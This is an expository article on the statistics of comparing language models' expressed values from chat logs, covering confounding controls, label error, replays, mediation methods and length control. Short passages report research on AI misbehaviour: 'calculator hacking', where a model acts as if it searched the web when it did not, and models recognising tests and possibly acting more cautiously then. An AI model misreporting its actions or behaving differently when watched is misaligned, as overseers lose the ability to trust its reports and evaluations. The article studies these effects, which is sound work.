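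The exact M shape also requires the hidden causes to be uncorrelated. In Pearl's example they are two attitudes, and income and upbringing probably influence both. If the correlation between the hidden causes is 0.2, and each arrow also has a strength of 0.2, the estimate is biased even without controlling for the collider, and controlling for it reduces the bias by almost 30%. The case for controlling is stronger if the collider is also a confounder. With every arrow at 0.2, the bias is then 0.056 without the control and 0.0017 with it. Controlling produces the larger bias only when the arrows that form the M are very strong.

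In simulations, M-bias is usually small. Liu, Brookhart and colleagues simulated 178 scenarios in *Implications of m bias in epidemiologic studies* (2012). According to Ding and Miratrix, the bias was small in most of them unless the collider had a very strong association with the hidden causes. Banack and colleagues put typical M-bias below 5%, rising to between 10% and 25% when variables interact or are very common.

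Opening values meet the conditions under which controlling is the better choice. They may be colliders, but controlling for them also helps block the confounding path through a user's taste in models. Pearl is right that the control can do harm in principle, but leaving it out would probably do more harm.

That argument applies only to variables settled before the model could affect them. It does not justify controlling for a value that a user first expresses in the tenth message. In that case, the false association has fewer arrows to pass through in the causal diagram, and the control may also remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

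## Measuring controls without letting the model's own text in

An analyst can control for a user's task or values only through a label that a language model produced after reading some text. If that text included the deployed model's replies, the label may partly describe that model, even if it is called "task" or "user values".

In the 2025 study, Huang and colleagues gave the labeller the whole transcript for every label. For the task, they asked it, "What task is the AI assistant in the conversation asked to perform?" For user values, they told it to analyse the user's messages, but it could also see Claude's replies. In the 2026 study, Anthropic labelled user values, task and topic by the same process as Claude's own values. Labelling Claude's values requires reading its replies, so the labeller probably read whole conversations in that study too.

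### How a reply can change the task label

Suppose a user writes, "My manager rejected my proposal again. What should I do?" A labeller who reads the whole exchange may call the task "emotional support" if the model answers with comfort, but "career advice" if it answers with a list of steps.

Suppose 100 users of model W and 100 users of model R send exactly this message. W replies warmly to 70 of them and R to 30, a real difference of 40 percentage points. The labeller chooses "emotional support" after 80% of the warm replies and 20% of the others.

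| Task label | Warm replies from W | Warm replies from R |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 56 of 62 (90%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |
| Career advice | 14 of 38 (37%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

The gap is now 27 points in each row. Controlling for task has removed 13 points of a real difference, even though every user asked for the same thing.

This is controlling for a consequence of the outcome, Model 18 in the catalogue by Cinelli and colleagues. If W and R were equally warm, the table would correctly show no gap, but only if the label depended on nothing else about the model. A transcript also contains the model's follow-up questions and the length and layout of its replies.

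Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, draw a similar diagram for organizations' written responses to a consultation on the EU's AI Act. Several of an organization's attitudes shape the same document, so controlling for a label taken from that document can create an artificial association between them. A chat transcript is more complicated because it has two authors.

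### First message, user turns or full transcript

The simplest protection is to show the labeller only the user's first message, which can't contain anything the model wrote in that conversation. The labeller also can't tell which model will answer, so it can't favour one model's conversations over another's.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) studied what users do after a model refuses a request. Its controls, a numerical summary of content and a risk score, came only from the user's opening message. In logs from Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message than users who got an answer. With the controls, the difference was 3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. Opening messages can therefore carry a lot of information about what users would have done anyway.

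Users' first messages don't capture everything that needs controlling for. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) points out that text often captures only part of the true confounder, and the rest still biases the comparison. Some people open with "hi". Others ask for feedback on a resignation letter and mention in their fifth message that they are seriously ill. A label based on the first message misses the illness, which came before the conversation, may have influenced which model they chose, and would make most replies warmer.

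Showing the labeller all of the user's messages but none of the model's would reveal the illness if the user mentions it. However, users will mention more illnesses to a model that asks what is wrong than to one that just edits the letter. Controlling for a mentioned illness can then create a false gap, just as controlling for a stated wish for comfort can. The model also influences what users write, since people accept its suggestions and borrow its words. And a message like "The second one, but shorter" can be hard to label without the reply before it.

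The full transcript resolves such references and gives the best description of what a conversation was about, so it is the right source for counting how many conversations ended up being about burnout. But using it doesn't reliably capture needs that users raise late in a conversation either. Tamkin and colleagues checked their tool's summaries and found that the main failure was in long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics as of May 2026, and the tool assigns each conversation to only one group when it clusters open-ended answers.

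The user's first message is the best of the three for comparing models. It leaves some confounding, but an analyst can often guess the direction. For example, if people who want comfort pick the warmer model, its lead in warmth will look too large. Errors from labels that include the model's replies are harder to predict. When the first message is only a greeting, the first one that contains a request is a reasonable substitute, since the model has had little chance to influence it.

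An analyst could also label the same conversations twice, once from the first message and once from the full transcript. If using the transcript moves 5% of Sonnet's conversations into an emotional category but only 2% of Opus's, either Sonnet's replies are affecting the labels or its users reveal more later. Both are reasons not to use the transcript label as a control.

### What users bring from earlier conversations

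A user's first message comes before the model's reply in that conversation, but a regular user may have read hundreds of replies in earlier ones. Some chatbots also store notes about a user and give them to the model in new conversations. A user who discussed a divorce in March might start a conversation in May with "The weekend was bad again." The notes give the model context that a labeller who sees only the message lacks. They also depend on what the model led the user to disclose in March.

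A user's past conversations with a model can affect how they start a new one, even if the model has no memory of them. Someone who has had good conversations with Sonnet about their feelings may learn to mention feelings at the start. Someone whose request was refused may open a new chat and word it more innocently.

Kireyev found a case where returning users distorted a result. In one set of risky conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, a refusal appeared to make users 8.2 points more likely to send another message, although the estimate was very uncertain. Users retried or escalated the refused request in 78% of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points. The study's margins of error account for the same people appearing repeatedly but, as Kireyev notes, not for one conversation influencing the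 next.

Even when earlier conversations have shaped a person's opening message, that message is usually still a good control for estimating the effect of swapping the model once. It is not a good control for estimating the effect of using the model for months, which requires information from before the person started using it.

Political scientists have studied this timing problem in surveys. *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines when an experimenter should measure a trait that might change how people respond to a treatment. Asking about the trait beforehand can prime people to react differently, but asking afterwards lets the treatment change their answers.

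Blackwell and colleagues use the example of an experiment in Kenya, in which people heard a campaign speech that either did or didn't mention land rights. A simple analysis suggested that mentioning land rights increased support by 25 to 50 percentage points more among people who felt insecure about their own land than among others. The experimenters had asked a random half of participants about land insecurity before the speech and the rest after it. Blackwell and colleagues calculated the worst case for those asked afterward. If the timing of the question affected the answers of more than 7% of people, the data couldn't establish even the direction of the difference, and they considered 12% a reasonable value.

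Conversation logs avoid the priming half of this dilemma, because users write their first messages whether or not anyone analyses them. A sign-up question about what someone wants from a chatbot might prime them. Blackwell and colleagues recommend using information from an outside source, or from a survey done long before the experiment. A chatbot company similarly knows a user's country, sign-up date, and the tasks they brought in the weeks before a new model came out. The new model can't have influenced any of this, although its predecessor might have, and people's needs may have changed since.

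### How label errors leave a false gap in place

Even a label based on the right text will sometimes be wrong. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) gives the example of income, which people often misreport. If income is a confounder, controlling for the misreported figure removes less of the confounding than controlling for actual income would.

The earlier example of two identical models shows how much less of the gap a control removes when the task labels are imperfect. Creative writing made up 60% of A's conversations and 20% of B's. Both models expressed strong support in 50% of creative conversations and 10% of coding ones. The raw gap was 16 points, and controlling for perfect task labels would remove it. Now suppose the labeller is right 80% of the time for both tasks and both models.

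Out of 100 conversations with each model, the labels come out as follows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Creative, labelled creative | 48 | 16 |
| Coding, labelled creative | 8 | 16 |
| Creative, labelled coding | 12 | 4 |
| Coding, labelled coding | 32 | 64 |

Among conversations labelled creative, the rates of strong support are

A: (48 × 50% + 8 × 10%) / 56 = 44.29%

B: (16 × 50% + 16 × 10%) / 32 = 30.00%

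Among those labelled coding, they are

A: (12 × 50% + 32 × 10%) / 44 = 20.91%

B: (4 × 50% + 64 × 10%) / 68 = 12.35%

The gaps are 14.29 and 8.56 points. If people use the two models equally, 44% of all conversations have the creative label and 56% the coding label, so

adjusted difference = 0.44 × 14.29 + 0.56 × 8.56 = 11.1 points

The control has removed only about 5 of the 16 points because the "creative" label is less accurate for B's conversations than for A's. Of the conversations with that label, 86% of A's are actually creative writing, compared with half of B's.

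Labels have to be very accurate before the false gap goes away. It is still 6.7 points when they are 90% accurate, 3.7 points at 95%, and 0.8 points at 99%. The mix of tasks differs much less between models from the same company. In the earlier estimate, the false gap between Opus and other models was a little over 2 points. Labels that are 80% accurate would leave about 1.5 points, still around three quarters of the smallest gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

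Missing labels, such as the many blank user values in the 2025 data, cause a similar problem. Suppose 40% of users want comfort, and the labeller identifies half of them and never mislabels anyone else as wanting it. If the share of users who want comfort differs only slightly between models, controlling for that label leaves about five eighths of the confounding.

Noise in the treatment label can make results more cautious. Kireyev notes that if errors in labelling refusals are unrelated to the outcome, they pull the estimate toward zero and can't reverse its sign. Errors in a control, however, leave the original confounding in place, whether it was exaggerating a real difference, hiding it or reversing it.

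Errors that differ between models are worse. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works out a simple case in which a labeller scores one group too high by δ/2 and the other too low by δ/2. The errors average zero overall, but the estimated difference is wrong by δ. If Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled the 2026 conversations, labelled its own replies warm one percentage point too often and Opus's one point too rarely, the estimated gap between them would be wrong by 2 points.

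Overall accuracy gives little protection against this. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulated three labellers measuring an outcome whose true treatment effect was 1.0. The first made random errors and produced an estimate of about 0.62. The other two were more accurate overall but made systematic errors, and their estimates were further from 1.0.

### Correcting the estimate

An analyst who knows the labeller's error rates can sometimes undo the damage. In the example, 24.8% of A's conversations have the creative label and show strong support, and 9.2% have the coding label and show it. Let x be the share that truly are creative and show strong support, and y the share that truly are coding and show it. Then

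0.8x + 0.2y = 24.8%

0.2x + 0.8y = 9.2%

which gives x = 30% and y = 4%. The same method recovers A's true mix of tasks, 60% creative and 40% coding. Dividing gives rates of 30/60 = 50% and 4/40 = 10%. Doing this for B gives the same two rates, and the false gap disappears.

The correction assumes that the error rates are the same whether or not a conversation shows strong support. A label based on the whole transcript is likely to break this assumption, because the reply affects both the label and the outcome. A label based on the first message is more likely to meet it.

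Another approach, simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), adds extra noise to the labels, records how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview answers, used it to check results that relied on labels from language models. The same predictor remained the most important, but some others lost statistical significance. SIMEX estimates can be sensitive to the curve used to extrapolate. In the A and B example, lowering the accuracy from 80% to 70% raises the false gap from 11.1 to 13.9 points. A straight line through those two figures would predict a gap of 5.4 points at perfect accuracy, when the right answer is zero.

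Both methods deal with simple, known kinds of error. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) argues that errors in model-made labels are often related to the characteristics researchers are studying, and can then bias an estimate in any direction. The more general remedy is to have people label a random sample of each model's conversations, then use the differences between their labels and the machine's to correct each model's results separately.

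### How well people have checked the labels

That remedy conflicts with Anthropic's privacy rules. Huang and colleagues instead checked labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which may not resemble ordinary ones. Reviewers agreed with the labeller about user values in 93.8% of cases and about how Claude responded to those values in 90.0%, both lower than the rate for Claude's own values. With so few conversations, the figure for user values has a margin of error of 5.6 points. Six people shared the reviewing, but the team didn't test whether they agreed with one another.

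Huang and colleagues didn't check task labels, because they took the method from Tamkin and colleagues, whose reviewers had judged 93% of summaries of random conversations accurate. Those reviewers assessed whether a summary accurately reflected "the exchange", which includes the model's replies. A label such as "emotional support" can therefore pass this test and still be a bad control if the user wanted career advice and the model offered comfort.

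The 2026 study's translation test, as The Decoder describes it, keeps the content of conversations fixed, so a change in the labels suggests a bias between languages or a loss in translation. In a similar test for models, researchers would rewrite Opus's replies in Sonnet's style without changing the advice, then check whether the labeller found different values.

Running the labeller several times doesn't show whether its scores measure what the analyst needs. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina had a language model score 348 consultation responses five times for the organizations' concern about AI safety, concern about rights and support for explainability. The scores agreed almost perfectly between runs (above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their correlations with the same organizations' survey answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. Organizations may say different things in public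 and in a survey, so the labeller wasn't necessarily misreading the text. But an analyst who controls for user values wants to know what users were looking for, which could differ from what they typed in the same way.

There is also no settled way to run such checks. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) reviewed studies that use text to remove confounding and found inconsistent evaluation practices. For labels that serve as outcomes, *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami and colleagues, 2022) recommends developing the categories on one part of the data and estimating effects on another, so that the categories don't fit quirks of the sample. Anthropic's list of values meets this standard because it came from separate conversations in 2025. Its four axes came from the same conversations it used to compare the models, but with more than 300,000 of them,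 overfitting is probably a minor concern.

The checks so far mostly measure average accuracy, but a comparison of models depends on whether accuracy differs between them. Finding such a difference takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a labeller is right 95% of the time for one model and 93% for another, reviewers would need to read about 2,200 conversations from each.

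## Experiments, replays and mediation methods

Even with accurate labels, an analyst has to think of the right controls. Companies can often avoid this problem because they can decide which model a user gets and have several models answer the same message.

| Design | What it estimates | What has to hold | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of users | Total effect | The analyst drops nobody because of how a conversation went | Users get a model they didn't choose |
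| Same first message to each model | Effect on the first reply | The messages are typical of real use | Nothing after the first reply counts |
| New reply to a recorded conversation | Direct effect on that reply | Each model runs as it would in service | Another model shaped the conversation |
| Fixed test scenarios | Direct effect in those scenarios | Models treat a test like real use | The scenarios may be unlike real use |
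| Simulated users | Total effect on simulated conversations | Simulated users react as people do | Checking this requires real users |
| Before and after a release | Total effect | Nothing else changed at the same time | Usage keeps changing anyway |

### Assigning users at random

Randomly assigning users to models gives the total effect without any controls, and the experiment can be fairly small. A company needs about 6,300 users per model, with one conversation each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 standard deviations, which is the smallest gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It needs only about 110 users per model for the 0.38 gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

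Some users will manually switch to the other model, perhaps because they dislike the tone of the one they got. Dropping them would bring self-selection back, so the analyst should keep them in their original group. For the same reason, any filter for subjective conversations should look only at the opening message. Keeping the users who switched dilutes the effect. If a fifth of each group switched, and they were otherwise like everyone else, the 22-point effect in the W and R example would shrink to 0.6 × 22, or about 13 points. This smaller figure is the effect of changing the default model, which is often what a company wants to know.

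A company can randomly assign a model to each conversation or to each user. Assigning by conversation measures the effect of swapping the model in a single conversation, but the user's habits and any stored notes carry over from conversations with the other model. If each user keeps the same model for months, the experiment also captures changes in what people bring to the model. Both designs require both models to be in service already, so a company can't use them to find problems before release.

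Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, also prevents users from choosing which model answers them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a user sends one instruction to two anonymous models at once and rates which response is better. Users can't pick a model for its reputation, so the two first replies are a fair comparison. If the user then sends a second message to both models, it is a reaction to both replies, and nobody can tell which model prompted it. People who visit the site to compare models may also make different requests from people who want help with a resignation letter.

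### Replaying the first message

In a replay, researchers give several models the same recorded text and compare their next replies. If the text is a user's first message, the replay needs no live users, and a company can run it before releasing a model. The user hasn't yet reacted to the model, so the model's total and direct effects on the first reply are the same.

Replays also need smaller samples, because both models answer each message. If the two models' positions on an axis have a correlation of 0.7 across messages, detecting the 0.05 gap takes about 1,900 messages instead of 6,300 users per model.

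A replay's result applies to the people whose messages the analyst used. If those messages come only from Sonnet's users, the replay shows how Opus would answer those users, but Opus's own users may ask for different things. Each model should also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), stored notes and tools it would have in deployment. Otherwise the replay compares the models under conditions that users never encounter.

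A model's first reply is not enough to determine how it behaves later in a conversation. For example, models that give similar answers to an opening question about a job offer may respond very differently once the user admits to being miserable.

### Replaying longer conversations

An analyst can study later replies by keeping a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and having a new model write the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

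The method can also separate direct and indirect effects. Suppose a company has randomly assigned users to models W and R, and the warmth rates in the original example describe the last reply of each conversation. The company takes the conversations from both groups and regenerates the last reply in each one with both models.

| Who writes the last reply | In R's conversations | In W's conversations |
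|---|---|---|
| R | 32% | 44% |
| W | 42% | 54% |

Reading down a column gives a direct effect of 10 points. Reading across a row gives an indirect effect of 12.

The 42% combines W's reply with what the user said to R. Natural effects are normally unobservable because they depend on a combination like this. Tingley, Yamamoto and Imai point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* that even experiments that randomize both the treatment and the intermediate variable don't usually solve this problem. A replay can solve it, because the user's messages to R already exist and W can reply to them.

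Replays also account for any distress that labels miss. A model can detect that a user is upset only from the text and other information it receives, so if both models receive exactly the same input, they receive the same signs of distress.

However, the recorded conversation contains R's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Models tend to adapt to the style of the conversation so far, so W may write more coldly after five cold replies from R than after five of its own. Part of W's usual manner is then counted in the indirect effect instead of the direct effect. Comparing the result with a replay of first messages, which follow no earlier replies, gives some idea of how much this matters.

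In a similar comparison at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue one set of conversations that users had begun with GPT-5.2 and another that users had begun with GPT-5.4 itself. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the measured rates differed between the two sets by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Some of that difference may come from changes in what users asked for, since the conversations date from different periods.

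Larger errors came from differences between the replay and the real service. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The replay was much better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, and was correct 84% of the time when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

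Differences in expressed values are usually smaller than that. A value that appears in 20% of one model's replies and 22% of another's differs by a factor of only 1.1. Among the 9 categories of misbehaviour that changed by a factor of less than 1.5 with GPT-5.4, the replay beat a forecast of no change in only 3. Rare misbehaviour is harder to forecast than common values, but an analyst should still regenerate both models' replies instead of comparing new replies from one with original replies from the other, because many differences between the replay and the real service then affect both sides equally.

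People outside the companies can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with each of three models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less, so the dataset is useful for broad comparisons but probably too crude to detect small differences.

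### Fixed scenarios

Researchers can also write the messages themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests to test how twelve models handle conflicting values, in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, published on Anthropic's blog. In one request, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. A grading model scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

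In over 220,000 scenarios, at least two of the twelve models differed meaningfully. In more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Compared with the other models, Claude models gave more weight to "ethical responsibility", OpenAI models to efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok to emotional depth.

The scenarios don't represent ordinary use, and the profiles of individual models come only from the scenarios where the models disagreed most. This is a good way to find differences, but it makes the models look further apart than they would across all the scenarios. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also acknowledge bias from taking the values from Claude's own conversations and from using Claude models for most of the grading.

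Choosing difficult cases can also give the wrong impression of which way a model has changed. OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real requests that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these prompts predicted the direction correctly 7 times, and the replays did so 12 times.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. For every standard evaluation, including coding tasks and exam questions, it labeled at least 98.9% of conversations as evaluations. It gave that label to only about 5% of real conversations and about the same share of replayed ones. Value dilemmas may be harder to recognize as tests than exam questions, but if a model acts more cautiously when it detects a test, fixed scenarios will overstate its caution in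 real use.

### Simulated users

A language model can play the user and react to each reply, so a simulated conversation can include the indirect effect that replays leave out. The simulation estimates the total effect only if simulated users react to a warm or blunt reply as real people would.

In an Alignment Forum post described as an interim note, a researcher named Tim ranked the values of several models using the public part of the data from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues. Tim then checked the rankings in longer conversations run by Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor talks to the model under test. Within most of the four models tested, a value that ranked above another in single replies also tended to score higher in conversation. Differences between models carried over for some pairs of models but not others. The check covered only 20 pairs of values, with four conversations each,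 and cost about $150.

Fixed scenarios are therefore an uncertain guide to how models differ in conversation. But unlike ordinary users, the auditor was instructed to probe particular values, so the test is weak evidence of what real users would experience. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve forecasts of misbehaviour. The most direct way to validate simulated users would be to repeat a finished experiment with them. If one model led 5% more real users to ask for comfort, it should do the same with simulated ones.

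### Comparing the weeks around a release

When a company replaces its default model, everyone's model changes on the same day, regardless of which model they prefer. Anthropic suggests profiling a model's expressed values before and after its release to flag unexpected shifts. If nothing else changed, the difference between the two profiles is the total effect of the replacement.

Conditions other than the model usually change too. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that the typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. The reverse was true only for the largest changes. Updates to system prompts caused some of the variation, and a change in what users ask for could cause more.

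A comparison group helps. Suppose warm replies rise from 32% to 40% of conversations among users whose default model changed, and from 30% to 33% among users of a product that kept the old one. Subtracting the second change from the first gives

(40 − 32) − (33 − 30) = 5 points

This is a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that without the release, warmth would have changed by the same amount in both groups. An analyst can test the method on earlier dates with no release, where the estimate should be roughly zero.

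If users can choose when to move to the new model, the analyst should compare everyone who had access with everyone who didn't, because early adopters may differ from other users. A company can avoid most of these problems by releasing the model to a random share of users first, which turns the first weeks into an experiment.

### Why one regression can't follow a conversation

Researchers who have only logs can't rerun the models or assign users to them. They have to estimate direct effects statistically, and an ordinary regression can give a wrong estimate when a user's message is both a reaction to one reply and a cause of the next.

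Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied this problem in conversations from Crisis Text Line, a text-message counselling service. Counsellors used more positive language in conversations that went well. That could mean positive language helps, or that people who are easier to help make counsellors sound more positive. In an extreme case, counsellors say "you're welcome" when people thank them, but telling counsellors to say it more often wouldn't improve anything.

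They separated two sources of error. The first is assignment, since counsellors on night shifts may meet different people than counsellors on day shifts do. Because the service assigns conversations roughly at random within a shift, they compared counsellors who worked the same shifts. The second is interaction, since a counsellor's behaviour is partly a reaction to the other person. So they measured each counsellor's habits in one half of their conversations and the results in the other half, which kept a particularly grateful person from affecting both measurements.

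They applied this to the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors. At first, counsellors with longer conversations seemed much better at bringing them to a proper close. Most of that link disappeared once habits and results were measured in different conversations, and the link that remained within shifts was not statistically significant. Positive language also lost most of its apparent benefit. Writing longer messages and echoing the other person's words still looked promising for improving ratings.

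This method estimates what would happen if a different counsellor took the conversation, much like the total effect of swapping one model for another. It doesn't show what would happen if the same counsellor wrote a different fifth message, which Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil consider a harder question and leave to future work. An analyst could use the same split to test whether warmer models lead users to disclose more, but would need dozens of models or system prompts, because three models are too few to show a pattern.

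The harder question requires estimating the effect of individual messages. In the invented data below, a company randomly assigned 100 users to model A and 100 to model B. The model writes a first reply, the user answers, and the model writes a second reply. The percentages show how often the second reply is warm.

| First reply and user's answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warm reply, user voices an emotional value | 60 users, 70% | 30 users, 60% |
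| Warm reply, user doesn't | 20 users, 50% | 10 users, 40% |
| Cool reply, user voices an emotional value | 5 users, 40% | 15 users, 30% |
| Cool reply, user doesn't | 15 users, 20% | 45 users, 10% |

Overall, A's second reply is warm for 57% of users and B's for 31%, a total effect of 26 points. The direct effect, with only the user's answer held fixed, is 22 points. Ten of those points come from A's 10-point lead in each row. The other 12 arise because A starts warmly 40 points more often, and a warm start makes a warm second reply 30 points more likely whatever the user says.

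A regression that controls for both the first reply and the user's answer gives 10 points, because it removes the effect of A's warmer start. Leaving out the first reply and comparing users who gave the same kind of answer gives gaps of 17.7 and 21.7 points, or 19.5 on average. These estimates are also distorted, because the first reply affects both the user's answer and the second reply and so confounds the relation between them. A single regression can't treat the first reply as both a mediator of the model's effect and a confounder for the user's answer.

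### Sequential g-estimation

One solution is sequential g-estimation, a two-stage method from biostatistics that estimates the controlled direct effect. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) recommend it in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* and apply it to questions such as how the historical use of ploughs affects women's participation in politics today.

1. Regress the outcome on the model, the first reply and the user's answer, along with anything relevant from before the conversation. Keep only the coefficient on the user's answer. In the table, voicing an emotional value adds 20 points in every comparison.
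2. Subtract that effect from the outcome wherever the user voiced the value. Since 65% of A's users did so, A's rate becomes 57 − 0.65 × 20 = 44%. For B it becomes 31 − 0.45 × 20 = 22%.
3. Compare the adjusted outcomes between the models, controlling only for things from before the conversation. The difference is 22 points, the correct direct effect.

The first stage controls for the first reply to measure the effect of the user's answer. The last stage leaves the first reply out, so the estimate still includes the effect that runs through that reply. The analyst has to calculate the margin of error for both stages together, because the 20 points are themselves an estimate.

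The simple version assumes that the user's answer has the same effect after a warm first reply as after a cool one. If asking for comfort changes the second reply only after a cool start, subtracting 20 points from everyone is wrong. Zhou and Wodtke (2018) propose an alternative, regression-with-residuals, that allows for such differences.

### Weighting

Weighting reaches the same answer without a model of how the user's answer affects the second reply. To estimate the direct effect when nobody voices an emotional value, the analyst starts with the users who didn't voice one. This group contains too few people who got a warm first reply, because warm replies encouraged users to open up. Each conversation therefore gets the weight

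1 / (probability of the user's answer, given the model and the first reply)

After a warm reply, 25% of users didn't voice the value, so each of them gets a weight of 4. After a cool reply, 75% didn't, so each gets a weight of 4/3. A's 20 conversations with a warm start then count as 80 and its 15 with a cool start as 20, which restores the original mix. Its weighted rate is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%

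For B, the same calculation gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%, so the difference is again 22 points.

Weighting depends on getting those probabilities right, and it becomes unstable in long conversations because the weights multiply. If a user's action had a one-in-four probability at each of ten turns, the conversation gets a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, so a few unusual users can determine the result.

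### What both methods require

Sequential g-estimation and weighting rest on the same two assumptions about unmeasured causes:

- Among users who are alike on everything recorded before the conversation, nothing unrecorded affects both which model they got and how warm the later replies are.
- Among users who are also alike in their model and in everything recorded up to their answer, nothing unrecorded affects both that answer and the later replies.

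Random assignment guarantees the first assumption but not the second. Both methods solve the problem of the *recorded* first reply, but unlabelled distress can still bias their estimates, as it does those of an ordinary regression.

Benkeser, Díaz and Carone (2021), in *Statistical Learning in Mediation Analysis*, explain that the data can't determine natural effects when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome, as the first reply does here. The data can still determine interventional effects if the analyst has measured all the confounders, according to *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024).

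Both methods also need a label for each turn. The 2026 study's labels cover whole conversations, so Anthropic would have to relabel the conversations turn by turn before anyone could apply either method. Since Anthropic can run its own models, replays would usually be easier and require weaker assumptions. Mediation methods are more useful for outside researchers with logs, and for models that are no longer available.

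### Length and style control

Model evaluators have already used this kind of adjustment on a large scale, but to hold fixed a feature of the *model's* text instead of the user's. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, a version of GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge preferred longer answers, so a model could rank higher by being wordy. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

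Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They treated length as an unwanted mediator and fitted the equation

chance of winning = logistic(model + length difference + instruction difficulty)

where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. They then set the length term to zero and calculated each model's win rate again. This is an estimate of a controlled direct effect.

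The baseline model's win rate now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ratings also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the ranking.

The correction was imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether a model ever writes answers of about the same length as the baseline's. If it never does, the corrected win rate describes answers the model never wrote. Comparisons of expressed values have the same problem when users of one model often voice a value that users of the other almost never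 do.

AlpacaEval is now mostly of historical interest, since its judge and baseline are several generations old, but its idea of controlling for length is still used. In 2024, Chatbot Arena introduced "style control", which adds length and formatting, such as headings and lists, to the equation behind its ratings. By 2025, its main leaderboard used style control by default.

Researchers still disagree about whether style should count. Dubois and colleagues want evaluations to prioritize content over style, and note that their method makes sense only if you want to compare answers as if they had the same length. But a longer answer can be better because it explains more, and correcting for length then removes a real difference in quality. AlpacaEval originally didn't correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*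 argues that the right length is often unclear, and that evaluators should state the length they want in the prompt.

The case for style control is weaker for expressed values. A model expresses warmth largely through its style, and Depth vs. Brevity is one of Anthropic's four axes, so controlling for length on that axis would remove much of what it measures. The best reason to look at length is that a longer reply gives a labeller more opportunities to find any value. An analyst can test for this by asking Sonnet and Opus to answer the same messages in about 150 words. If Sonnet is still warmer, its lead doesn't depend on longer replies. But asking for brevity may itself make a model more curt, so this result should be reported alongside the ordinary comparison.

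## Checking, reporting and judging an estimate

When nobody can run an experiment or a replay, readers have to judge an estimate that comes from logs and a regression. An analyst can make this easier by doing four things in order:

1. Draw the causal diagram and publish it with the result.
2. Report the difference between models three times: with no controls, with only the controls fixed before the model replied, and with all controls.
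3. Test whether the model predicts each control among users whose first messages are similar.
4. Calculate how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

### The diagram

The diagram should include causes that the analyst suspects but couldn't record, such as distress. Choosing controls from it is then mechanical, and Cinelli and colleagues list free programs that do this, such as dagitty. The diagram also gives critics specific assumptions to dispute. For example, a reader who thinks Sonnet's replies lead people to ask for comfort can point out that it lacks an arrow from the model to user values.

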